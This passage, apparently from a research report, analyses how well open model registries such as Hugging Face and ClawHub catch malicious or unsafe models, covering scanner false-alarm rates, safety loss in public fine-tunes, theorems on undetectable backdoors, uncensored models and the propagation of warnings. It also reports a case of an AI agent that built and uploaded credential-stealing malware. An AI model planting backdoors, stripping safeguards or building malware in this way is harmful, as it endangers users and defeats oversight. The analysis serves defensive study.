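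### A 1% false-alarm rate over 3.27 million repositories

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious artifacts are rare enough. Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious models Düzgün reported and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless repositories. It would raise about 32,700 false alarms over 3.27 million repositories, so only about one alert in 6,500 would be real.

The general formula for precision is

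precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of artifacts that are malicious, *r* is the scanner's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate. On the 135 labeled families of Lan and colleagues, the same imaginary scanner would have a precision of 99%. On Hugging Face its precision would be 0.015%. The scanner is identical in both cases, and only *π* has changed.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 655,000. None of the tests on known files included enough harmless files to establish a rate that low. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that result alone is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%.

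Five is a minimum, so the true share of real alerts may be higher. If the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found among 105,000 recent uploads were typical of the whole registry, it would contain about 1,280, and one alert in 27 would be real. However, Ali and Case single out only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Narrowing the search also helps. All five of Malspark's finds were in GGUF repositories, where a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,260 false alerts. Malspark limited its alerts by testing for a few specific signs.

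Computers can easily scan this many models. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, so a hundred machines could scan the registry in about a week, not counting download time. Human review is much slower. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 5,450 hours, or three years of full-time work, to review 32,700 false alarms. Protect AI's list of flagged models already had more than 32,700 entries in April 2025, and Oliveira and Fiser reviewed only a small fraction of their findings on MCP servers by hand.

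The daily work is lighter once a registry has cleared its backlog. With about 2,500 new models a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 25 false alarms, which take about four hours to review. But at Malspark's rate of real cases, the reviewer would see one roughly every nine months, after dismissing some 6,500 false alarms, and could easily dismiss the real one too. At Ali and Case's rate, the reviewer would see about one a day and find the job much easier to take seriously.

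Someone also has to be willing to check whether a scanner's alert is correct. If a scanner flags a popular model, its publisher has a reputation to defend and many users have a reason to check. An alert on an adapter with 50 downloads may have to wait for a paid reviewer.

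## Whether fine-tunes and adapters get safety tests

A clean malware scan doesn't show how a model behaves. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) points out that a model's weights can't be read the way source code can. To check a fine-tune's behavior, someone has to run it and judge its answers.

There may be no reliable substitute for safety-testing each fine-tune. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 12 models with the official assistant models from the same families. How much a model's internal signal for refusing requests had changed was only weakly correlated (about −0.23) with how much worse it did on safety and other tests. One coding model had nearly the same refusal signal as its parent but the worst overall results in its family.

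Running a model also takes much longer than scanning its files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the time needed to install one language model at ten minutes or more. At that rate, a hundred machines would need over seven months to install all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face, before any testing began. ModelShield could scan the same models in about a week.

### Behavior that tests cannot find

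Testing also has a theoretical limit. A backdoor in a model is a hidden behavior that appears only on certain inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that outsiders cannot find by testing. Without a secret key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

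For some kinds of training, the paper proves the stronger result that even inspectors who can see the weights cannot find the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this result to language models. In that paper, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish honestly trained models from altered ones, even given their full architecture and weights. The result concerns obfuscated networks, which their makers have scrambled to hide how they work.

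The many-eyes argument fails for such a backdoor. Each user has practically no chance of noticing it, so a million users are no more help than ten.

Researchers have methods for finding cruder backdoors. Some detect statistical traces that backdoors leave in a model, but the 2022 paper shows that these methods would miss the backdoors it describes unless they could also solve the underlying hard problems. Han and Takahashi mention two tools, Mudjacking and Patcher, that repair a model after a hidden trigger has caused a failure. These tools help only after somebody notices the failure, which is less likely for a model with few users.

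The theorems show what a skilled attacker could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it on Hugging Face. Most safety problems in hobbyists' fine-tunes are probably accidental, and ordinary tests can find many of them.

### How harmless training data can weaken safeguards

Developers usually train their assistant models to refuse harmful requests. Further training can weaken this behavior even if the new data contains nothing harmful. One explanation in the research that Han and Takahashi review is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so a modest amount of later training can undo it.

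*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested how safety changes when models are fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Open models became more harmful after this training. GPT-4o-mini, a closed model trained on the same data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, became safer on average. The service's log showed that OpenAI had run a safety evaluation on the fine-tuned model, and the researchers suspect that the service includes other safeguards.

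In this case, a closed fine-tune got a check that an open one would normally not get. The case covers only one vendor's model, and Casper and colleagues noted that researchers have also used vendors' services to produce harmful fine-tunes. But the vendor can at least test every fine-tune automatically, however few people use it.

The same study fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini with identical settings and data, changing only the random seed, and their safety scores varied widely. A good score for one fine-tune is therefore weak evidence about another made the same way.

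*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that no mechanism checks derivatives before people use them, and that the gap between the tested model and the one in use widens with each generation.

### Eleven public fine-tunes

Most experiments on safety loss use models that the researchers trained themselves. For example, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) drew on the records of 834,963 Hugging Face models to identify the most common base models, adapter methods and datasets, then trained new models with them. It used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters so the work would fit on a university's shared computers. Experiments like this show how popular methods tend to affect safety, but they don't test any of the models that other people have uploaded.

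Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had fine-tuned, using 15 public test sets with 12,538 prompts in total. The prompts covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The safety score is the average share of harmful requests that a model handled safely. The table shows how far each fine-tune's score differed from that of the official assistant model in its family.

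| Fine-tune | Family | Purpose | Description mentions safety | Change in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | Conversation | Yes | −14.2 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | Programming | No | −13.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | Using software tools | No | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama | Programming | No | −3.1 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | Training on harmful examples | No | −2.7 |
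| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 |
| Abliterated | Llama | Removing refusals | Yes | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Llama | Using software tools | Yes | −1.1 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen | Checking content | Yes | +0.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | Step-by-step answers | No | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | Using software tools | Yes | +18.5 |

Eight of the eleven models became less safe, but a model's purpose did not reliably predict how much safety it lost. Sushi-Coder, whose maker trained it on programming examples, lost five times as many points as a model trained on harmful examples. Aegis-SFT-DPO lost the most, even though its maker used a content-safety dataset. The model that gained 18.5 points also refused harmless requests far more often, so part of its gain came from refusing more requests in general.

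The paper reports an average safety loss of 4.9 points for Llama models. But that average includes Meta's own base model, which never had the assistant training and so had none to lose. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. The four Qwen models gained 0.7 points on average, entirely because of the one large gain.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. When Han and Takahashi checked the judges' consistency on versions of the models with an added safety patch, all three judges agreed on only about 22% of answers. Each model also ran with the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which could explain why a model whose maker had removed its refusals seemed to lose only 1.9 points. Someone who runs these models without such instructions may get more harmful answers.

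The sample is also not representative, because the researchers chose varied models with informative descriptions and deliberately included some unsafe ones. They did not compare popular fine-tunes with obscure ones. The results still show that large accidental safety losses occur in models anyone can download, and that users can't identify those models from their descriptions.

### What publishers say about safety

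To find their models, Han and Takahashi took a snapshot of Hugging Face in January 2026 and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Qwen. They kept the 1,298 whose descriptions used words related to fine-tuning or safety, and used a language model to answer four yes-or-no questions about each description.

| Does the description explain the... | Yes | Share of 1,298 | Share of all 2,688 |
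|---|---|---|---|
| task? | 1,067 | 82% | 40% |
| training method? | 1,060 | 82% | 39% |
| training data? | 362 | 28% | 13% |
| safety aims or measures? | 147 | 11% | 5% |

The last column assumes that none of the descriptions removed by the keyword filter would have been rated "yes". That is reasonable for safety, since a description with no words about safety is unlikely to explain safety measures.

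Even 5% probably overstates how many publishers test for safety, because the question was about aims and measures, not tests. A publisher could be counted as a yes for announcing that a model no longer refuses anything. In their list of tested models, Han and Takahashi give "refusal removal" as one model's safety note. On the other hand, some publishers may run tests without mentioning them.

Derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and better-known model, did somewhat better. About 10% of them (324 of 3,353) were marked yes for safety. Their publishers may be more serious, or their descriptions may just be longer.

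An older study, *Responsible AI in the OSS* by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, found similar gaps across the whole registry. It analyzed 456,545 usable models from June 2024. Only 15.9% had any reported evaluation, which usually means a test of accuracy, and 2.2% had any description of risks or limitations. Individuals had published about 88% of the models. Hugging Face's guidelines divide the work of describing a model among developers, social scientists and managers, and a hobbyist working alone would have to fill all of these roles.

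Other estimates are higher. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which 18% reported information about bias. Part of the difference may come from automatic templates, which add a risks section with placeholder text such as "More information needed". Chakraborti and colleagues removed these placeholders before counting.

They also provide a rare breakdown by popularity. Among 7,092 models with public training data and known sizes, those with more likes were more likely to describe their risks, after adjusting for factors such as model size and the developer's team. But this link was not statistically significant in a simpler analysis, and the number of apps using a model made no clear difference. Among 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard, likes made no significant difference, and more accurate models were less likely to describe risks.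 The odds fell by 53% for each standard deviation increase in accuracy.

This modestly supports the idea that popular models get better safety documentation. Hugging Face has itself contributed to any such gap. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company writes thorough descriptions, covering social impacts and biases, for its most-downloaded models. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it doesn't help a fine-tune with 50 downloads.

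### Whether lasting communities form around models

Users might test models that their publishers don't. Linux had a stable community whose members learned the code over years and passed on what they knew. Choksi and colleagues looked for similar communities on Hugging Face by collecting every public comment and pull request (a proposed change) on 1,122,334 models between May 2022 and December 2024.

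Only 94,997 models, or 8.5%, had any community activity. These averaged about two participants each, and activity lasted 43 days on average, close to the six weeks in Hugging Face's spring report. Many comments came from people having trouble running the model, and most proposed changes were to its documentation. Outsiders can do little to improve the model itself, because changing the weights requires more training, and a developer with spare computing power usually prefers to build a new model.

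Some of the steepest declines in activity were on models with large communities of more than 100 participants, the reverse of the usual pattern in open-source software. Choksi and colleagues describe many of these users as nomadic because they move together from one new release to the next. Their example is people who run models on Apple computers, who move their discussions to each new model as it appears.

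Users who often switch models may bring useful knowledge from one to the next. Someone who has tried 20 fine-tunes of Qwen might quickly notice one that behaves oddly, but is unlikely to go back and run a new safety test on a year-old fine-tune.

The count leaves out conversations on Discord, Reddit and GitHub, so it understates how much people discuss models. Geneformer, a model for analyzing gene activity, is one exception. It attracted substantial technical contributions, and its maintainer replied to users' requests about data and code. Its users were researchers who needed to reproduce its results, so they had a reason to examine it closely.

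### Models with their safeguards removed

Models that their makers advertise as having no safeguards are a good test of whether scrutiny leads to action. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 such models in July 2026.

Counts of uncensored models vary with the definition. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. A language model classified them, and nobody checked its accuracy. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 by tracing links between models and datasets, but their count includes base models that had never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1.

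The labels are broadly accurate. Lin and colleagues asked 84 models from their list and 22 ordinary ones the same 55 harmful questions. The listed models answered 69% of the questions, compared with 23% for the ordinary ones. A separate 2025 study that 10a Labs cites found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Hugging Face lets users report models that break its rules, and Lin and colleagues say its moderation depends on these reports. They also treat a "Not For All Audiences" tag on a model's page as a sign that the company had identified the model as violating its policy, and they count 1,916 such models, or 16.5% of their list. They probably misread the tag. According to Hugging Face's newsletter, the tag can go in a repository's own description to warn visitors about violent or sexual content. The publisher may well have added it, so the 16.5% is not a reliable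 measure of moderation.

Hugging Face's content policy doesn't clearly ban these models. According to Stokel-Walker, it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards may not have been designed for any of those purposes. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the company as saying clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

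In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, which was a version of the open model GLM-5.3. Other models with similar marketing stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it on producing ransomware. The publisher of the removed model still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions first. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left the others.

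There are serious arguments for leaving many of these models up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says the result is just "an answering machine", which people can use for good or ill. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such tools possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but thinks distributing ready-made models to everyone clearly adds risk.

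Models openly labeled for uses that conflict with a clear policy have remained available. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent a central principle, including consent to how people's identities appear. Yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site whose file names openly described their use for making pornographic images of real celebrities.

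404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized to preserve such models because another registry, Civitai, had announced that it would ban models of real people. They downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Raymond's argument assumes that people who notice a problem want it fixed, but these users knew what the models did and wanted to keep them available.

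Outside researchers have had mixed success in prompting action. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and five other registries, but describe replies from only two, OpenCSG and WiseModel, which promised to improve their services.

Removing an original also does little to remove its copies. According to 10a Labs, each uncensored model has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies in other repositories. Three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them.

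### Adapters and their combinations

An adapter can change a model's behavior as much as a full fine-tune can. Lin and colleagues found that of 562 uncensored models whose makers described their training, 523 were trained with the family of methods that produces most adapters. In Han and Takahashi's table, Aegis-SFT-DPO is the only model its maker published as an adapter, and it lost the most safety, though one case isn't enough to generalize about adapters. Their census counts adapters and fine-tunes together, so it doesn't show whether adapters have worse safety documentation than fine-tunes.

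Users can also load several adapters at once, and nobody may have tested that combination. It often exists only on the user's computer, so it has no registry page with a download count or a place for others to report problems. Two adapters that each passed a safety test could still behave differently when used together.

There are too many combinations of adapters to test them all. With *n* adapters for one base model, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Hugging Face listed 617 adapters for Llama-3.2-1B in January 2026, which makes 190,036 pairs. Running Han and Takahashi's 12,538 prompts on every pair would produce about 2.4 billion answers to judge. Combining three adapters or varying their strengths would add more.

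Research on combining adapters has mostly concerned quality. *LoRAtorio* (2025) studies how to combine adapters for image generators, and warns that a badly trained one can distort the result and one with a strong effect can overpower the others. In one test, a quick comparison with the base model distinguished two deliberately damaged adapters from five sound ones. A check like this could quickly screen out defective adapters, but it wasn't designed to detect one that works well and makes a model more likely to help with fraud.

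Han and Takahashi provide some direct evidence on safety, because their patch is an adapter that users can add to an existing fine-tune. They made one patch from the official Llama assistant and tried it on all eight Llama models. It raised the average safety score by 8.5 points but worsened the overall results of one programming model, code-instruct. The Qwen patch also improved safety, but it increased needless refusals and reduced general ability more than the Llama patch did. Even an adapter meant to improve safety needed a separate test with each model.

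## Whether warnings and fixes reach derived models

Finding a fault in a model protects users of its derivatives only if the warning or fix reaches them too. Models that scanners have flagged are a good test of this because a possible fault has already been found and published, so only the later steps can fail.

### Where 16,977 flagged models turned up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with Protect AI's public list of flagged Hugging Face models as it stood in January 2026. They looked for signs of use in four places:

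- They searched GitHub for code that contained a flagged model's exact name.
- They checked which of those GitHub repositories also published software packages.
- They read the base-model tags on Hugging Face to find each model's recorded parents and fine-tunes.
- They searched the code of Spaces, the web apps that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | What they were linked to |
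|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Recorded fine-tunes | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hosted apps | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. People who install one may never learn which models its code uses.

Some of these references are harmless. The most-referenced flagged model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software, and the 350 repositories that mention it mostly do so in automated tests. The next is lxyuan/distilbert-student (name shortened), which classifies the sentiment of text in several languages. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted apps. One of the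 repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation platform that publishes container images built from the repository's code.

The model also has 24 recorded fine-tunes, of which only four had moved to the safer Safetensors format. Scanners had not checked most of the fine-tunes, but several had warnings about their pickle files.

A likely reason so many projects still refer to the model is that the warning is on its Hugging Face page, which a program never opens when it loads the model by name. Lack of attention can't explain it, because the model has 655,000 downloads. Obscurity matters more for the models derived from it. The 24 fine-tunes had 11,925 downloads between them, just over half the total for all 419 derived models. The other 395 averaged about 28 downloads each.

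### What a reference to a flagged model means

Nguyen and colleagues treat a flag as a sign of risk, not as proof that anyone has attacked a user through the model. A reference in code doesn't prove use either, since the code may be an abandoned student project or a list of models that nobody loads. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running, so the true number of users could be higher or lower than the counts.

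The study also has no comparison group. If 22% of similar models without flags also appeared in GitHub code, the warnings would seem to have had no effect, but if the figure were 60%, the warnings might have put off many developers. The sentiment model dates from 2023 and Protect AI's report on it from 2024, so some of the 449 projects may have adopted it before there was a warning. Those projects still count as failures of the last step, which is telling existing users, but they don't show that developers saw a warning and ignored it.

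A fine-tune doesn't necessarily inherit its parent's fault. Fine-tuning normally writes a new weights file, so code hidden in the parent's pickle file could run on the fine-tuner's computer without passing into the new model. A hidden branch in the model's structure or a behavior the parent learned in training is more likely to survive. Scanners had flagged 43 of the 419 derived models, but that count is a poor guide to how many are safe because so many fine-tunes hadn't been scanned.

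Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers load flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and turned each into a graph of how data and decisions move through the code. They used a program to find the most frequent patterns around a flagged model's name, and had 195 after removing overlapping results. None included a check of where the model came from, a comparison of its hash with a known value, or any step to clean the file. Some code did run checks before loading a model, but only practical ones, such as whether the computer already had a copy.

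This method finds common habits, so it could miss a security check that only a few careful developers wrote. A company might also check models before they reach the code. But the result is good evidence that such checks are not routine among these projects.

The researchers also identified 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way potentially relevant to its particular flaw, and judged 553 of them vulnerable. In 272 cases the loading function had no relevant safeguard, and in 261 the developer had left out or disabled one. The near-perfect match is limited evidence, however. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that the rules for judging the code resembled those used to flag the models, and that the paper had no evidence that anyone could exploit the code. The effect of leaving out a safeguard also depends on the library's default settings.

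### Missing parents

Warning the makers of derivative models requires knowing which models are derivatives. Hugging Face's base-model field is optional, and in *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out that nobody verifies what publishers enter. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a similar share from a later count, 29.6% (568,496 of 1,922,385 models).

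Some of the 70% of models without a tag were trained from scratch, so they have no parent to list. But the figure gives a rough upper limit on the number of derivatives that Nguyen and colleagues could have missed on Hugging Face. If every untagged model were a derivative, and tags were equally common in every family, the 419 recorded derivatives would represent about 1,400.

Publishers who name a parent are usually right. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their listed parents and found two that didn't match. A few others were closer to a different model than the one listed. For example, a compressed model whose listed parent was Qwen3-1.7B-Base had come from Qwen3-1.7B, the assistant version. This mistake matters if a warning applies to only one of the two. Still, missing labels are a bigger problem than false ones.

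Registries could probably fill in many missing parent models without asking publishers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) searched models' configuration files and descriptions and found a possible parent model for 93.46% of its dataset. These entries were unchecked text, and such an entry can be just the name of a folder on the maker's computer. Tools that compare weights could fill more of the gaps.

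The community has also exposed false claims about models' origins. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this and two other disputes as cases in which someone with the right skills happened to have a free weekend. All three involved models that had attracted wide attention, for which Raymond's argument should hold best.

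Warnings are harder to pass down a long family tree, even when every parent is on record. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew these trees from the recorded relationships among 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over the next four generations, and some lineages on the site were nearly 40 generations deep. If a warning travels only from maker to maker, and each passes it on with probability *s*, it reaches the *k*th generation with probability *s*^*k*. At 80% per step, a model four generations below the original has a 41% chance of getting the warning.

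Written descriptions seem to lose information when one model is derived from another. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derived models had a notice that their description was automatically generated. They didn't measure whether the missing details included warnings, but a user who reads only the child's page will see less about the model's origins and limits.

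### Why models are harder to update than libraries

Ordinary software has a fairly good system for spreading fixes. A project keeps a list of the libraries and versions it uses. When someone finds a flaw, a public advisory states which versions are affected, and a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot can compare the advisory with the list and propose an update. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest showing a scanner's warning when a program requests a flagged model, which would reach developers who never visit the model's page.

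Projects also change their models less often than their libraries. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects that use models.

| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals, as a share of changes | 8.3% | 23.1% |
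| Version updates, as a share of changes | No such category | 38.9% |

The category is missing partly because the researchers defined changes by tracking model names. A publisher can replace the files under an existing name, and a program that downloads the latest version will then get the new files without any change to its code, whether they contain a fix or a harmful change. Hugging Face advises developers to specify the exact version they use, which protects them from unwelcome changes but also means they won't receive fixes automatically. Software developers face the same choice with libraries, but advisories help them decide when to update. They also often delay library updates for fear of breaking something.

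Repairing a parent model doesn't automatically repair its derivatives. A conversion is the easiest to fix, because its maker can run the conversion program again on the repaired parent. Users can load an adapter with the repaired parent, but the adapter was trained on the old one, so someone should test the new combination. A full fine-tune contains an altered copy of the parent's weights, so its maker usually has to repeat the training. A hobbyist who has lost the data or moved on to another model may be unable or unwilling to do that.

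Closed models are a useful comparison because their vendors can notify customers and switch off old versions. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied open-source applications that had moved away from retired models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The vendors had given between two weeks and a year of notice, but an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown, when the application had already started to fail. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Moving an application that used a customized model took a median of nearly 700 added lines of code, compared with six for those that only sent prompts.

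These were retirements rather than security warnings, and a dangerous flaw might have prompted faster action. Kim also left out projects that never moved. Still, the result suggests that official notice often has little effect on developers until the old model stops working. A downloaded open model keeps working after its publisher withdraws it. This helps people who depend on the model, but it also means that a faulty version can stay in use indefinitely.

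### Copies that outlive a takedown

Removing a model from one registry often leaves copies on others. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 image-generation models across eight registries, all advertised by their makers for uses that major registries prohibit or restrict. About 41% were listings copied from another site. One archive accounted for 8,318 of these copies. Of those, 997 (12%) had already disappeared from Civitai, where they first appeared, but people could still download them through the archive.

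The 12% is a share of the archive's listings, so it doesn't measure how often takedowns fail. The same is true of the 63% that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found among models that members of an online forum had shared through a single archive. People have most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone, so this sample should contain unusually many deleted models. Both studies show that copies can remain easy to download long after a registry has acted.

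Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 942 repositories on Hugging Face itself, which came from 424 accounts. About 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one. A visitor who finds an unlabeled file has little reason to report it, and reports don't always bring quick action. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites an investigation that found some models that broke Hugging Face's rules were still available after almost five months, despite repeated requests to remove them.

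These studies mostly concern image models that people had a strong motive to preserve, so an ordinary faulty fine-tune may have fewer copies. But 10a Labs found that language models also spread between accounts and registries, and a copy of one of November's malicious GGUF files stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original. A matching hash confirmed that copy, but a new conversion of the same model would have a different hash.

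A takedown also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. It can make a fault harder to learn about, because users would expect to find a warning on the model's page. Someone who returns to a deleted page may not be able to tell whether the registry removed a dangerous file or the owner lost interest.

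## Who found malicious uploads, and how soon

Public reports of malicious uploads usually reveal who found them and sometimes how long they had been online. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare. In all seven, a security company or security researcher found the upload, and there is no public sign that an ordinary user reported it first.

### Five cases on Hugging Face and two on ClawHub

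In the earliest case, researchers at ReversingLabs (2025), a software security company, found two models on Hugging Face with code meant to give an attacker remote access to the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged either one.

In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a description taken almost word for word from the original, reached Hugging Face's list of top trending repositories. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the copy installed a program that stole data from Windows computers.

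Another impersonation campaign began that September. Pluto Security linked 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, according to a Russian news article, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attackers passed the repositories off as small test versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model. If a user agreed to run a repository's code, it secretly mined cryptocurrency on the user's server, and some versions also gave the attackers remote access.

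On 24 November 2026, a new account published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from servers. The security company JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded it for someone still unidentified. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent tested the program on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, which exposed its keys. Five hours later the account published another malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, of which only two were finished models, nine were technical tests, and two had names suggesting they were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

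In late January 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub. The skills told users to install an extra program, which stole their passwords and cryptocurrency. *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry. Koi judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

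ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal's checks and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that the new checks had not blocked. Three of them installed programs that steal data from Macs. The fourth posed as a financial adviser and steered people toward links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth pooled cryptocurrency from many users' agents in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before anyone else.

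The table adds the five GGUF repositories that Düzgün reported for the Malspark project.

| Case | First upload | Found | Finder | Downloads | Registry's response | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two remote-access models | Unknown | By 20 January 2025 | ReversingLabs | Unknown | Removed within 24 hours of the report | Nothing known |
| ClawHavoc skills | 27 January 2026 | 1–2 February | Koi | Thousands for some skills; total unknown | Removals, a reporting feature, then scanning | Many skills for a time |
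| Fake OpenAI model | Unknown | 7 May 2026 | HiddenLayer | Over 200,000, probably inflated | Removed | Unknown |
| Five skills that passed screening | 17 May 2026 for two; one by March; two unknown | By the end of May | Unit 42; JFrog had already reported one | Unknown | Deleted, accounts banned | Nothing known |
| Fake Qwen2 models | September 2026 | By late October | Pluto Security | Over 32,000, of which 28,412 for one | Accounts removed, main model blocked | One copy on 31 October |
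| Uploads by an AI agent | 24 November 2026 | Same day | JFrog | Unknown | All 13 repositories disabled the same day | Nothing known |
| Malicious GGUF files | 21 November 2026 | 26 November | Malspark | 2,807 by 28 November | All five disabled by 28 November | One copy on Ollama |

### Professionals, users and luck

Professional teams made these discoveries, rather than the crowd of users, but bulk scanning explains only some of them. Koi and Malspark each went through an entire registry, and ReversingLabs followed up on models that its own product had flagged automatically. But the fake OpenAI model was on the trending list, where anyone could see it, and Pluto Security found the first group of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

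Koi's audit comes closest to Raymond's idea of a user with a personal reason to look. According to the company's post, which is written in the voice of an AI agent, the audit began with a question about what was in the skills the agent was installing. Oren Yomtov, the researcher who ran the agent, checked every finding. Yomtov was therefore an OpenClaw user as well as a professional, with better tools and more time than most users.

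Ordinary users also had few ways to raise an alarm on ClawHub. According to Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills in Major Supply Chain Attack*, OpenClaw's creator added a feature for reporting skills only after Koi published its findings. Someone who became suspicious in January could have posted a warning elsewhere, but apparently couldn't have reported the skill through the registry. The lack of user reports in this case is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed.

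Individuals sometimes publish discoveries. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, posted on a personal website, halaali198 described a fake model that gave an attacker remote access. Every scanner result on the model's Hugging Face page was either "No issue" or "Queued". The disguise resembles the one in Pluto Security's case, though the two may be unrelated.

Most users have no reason to write a report like that. If someone flags a suspicious adapter and Hugging Face quietly deletes it, the public may never hear about it. Companies, however, gain publicity from their discoveries. Koi used the post about its findings to launch a tool that checks skills, and Unit 42's report lists Palo Alto Networks products, including one from Koi. The two ClawHub investigations therefore come from commercially connected companies. Because of these incentives, the published cases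 overrepresent professional finders and probably the more alarming attacks, though this doesn't make the findings false.

Some of the uploads may have come from security researchers. ReversingLabs thought the two models it found looked more like a test of a new method than a real attack. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* similarly reports that several models in an earlier batch flagged on Hugging Face, including one called goober2, seemed to come from a South Korean research network. If one professional only found another's experiment, the find is little evidence of how quickly anyone would catch a criminal.

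### Four counts of ClawHavoc

The number of malicious skills on ClawHub depends on who was counting:

- Koi found 341 in its audit of 1–2 February, or 12% of all skills.
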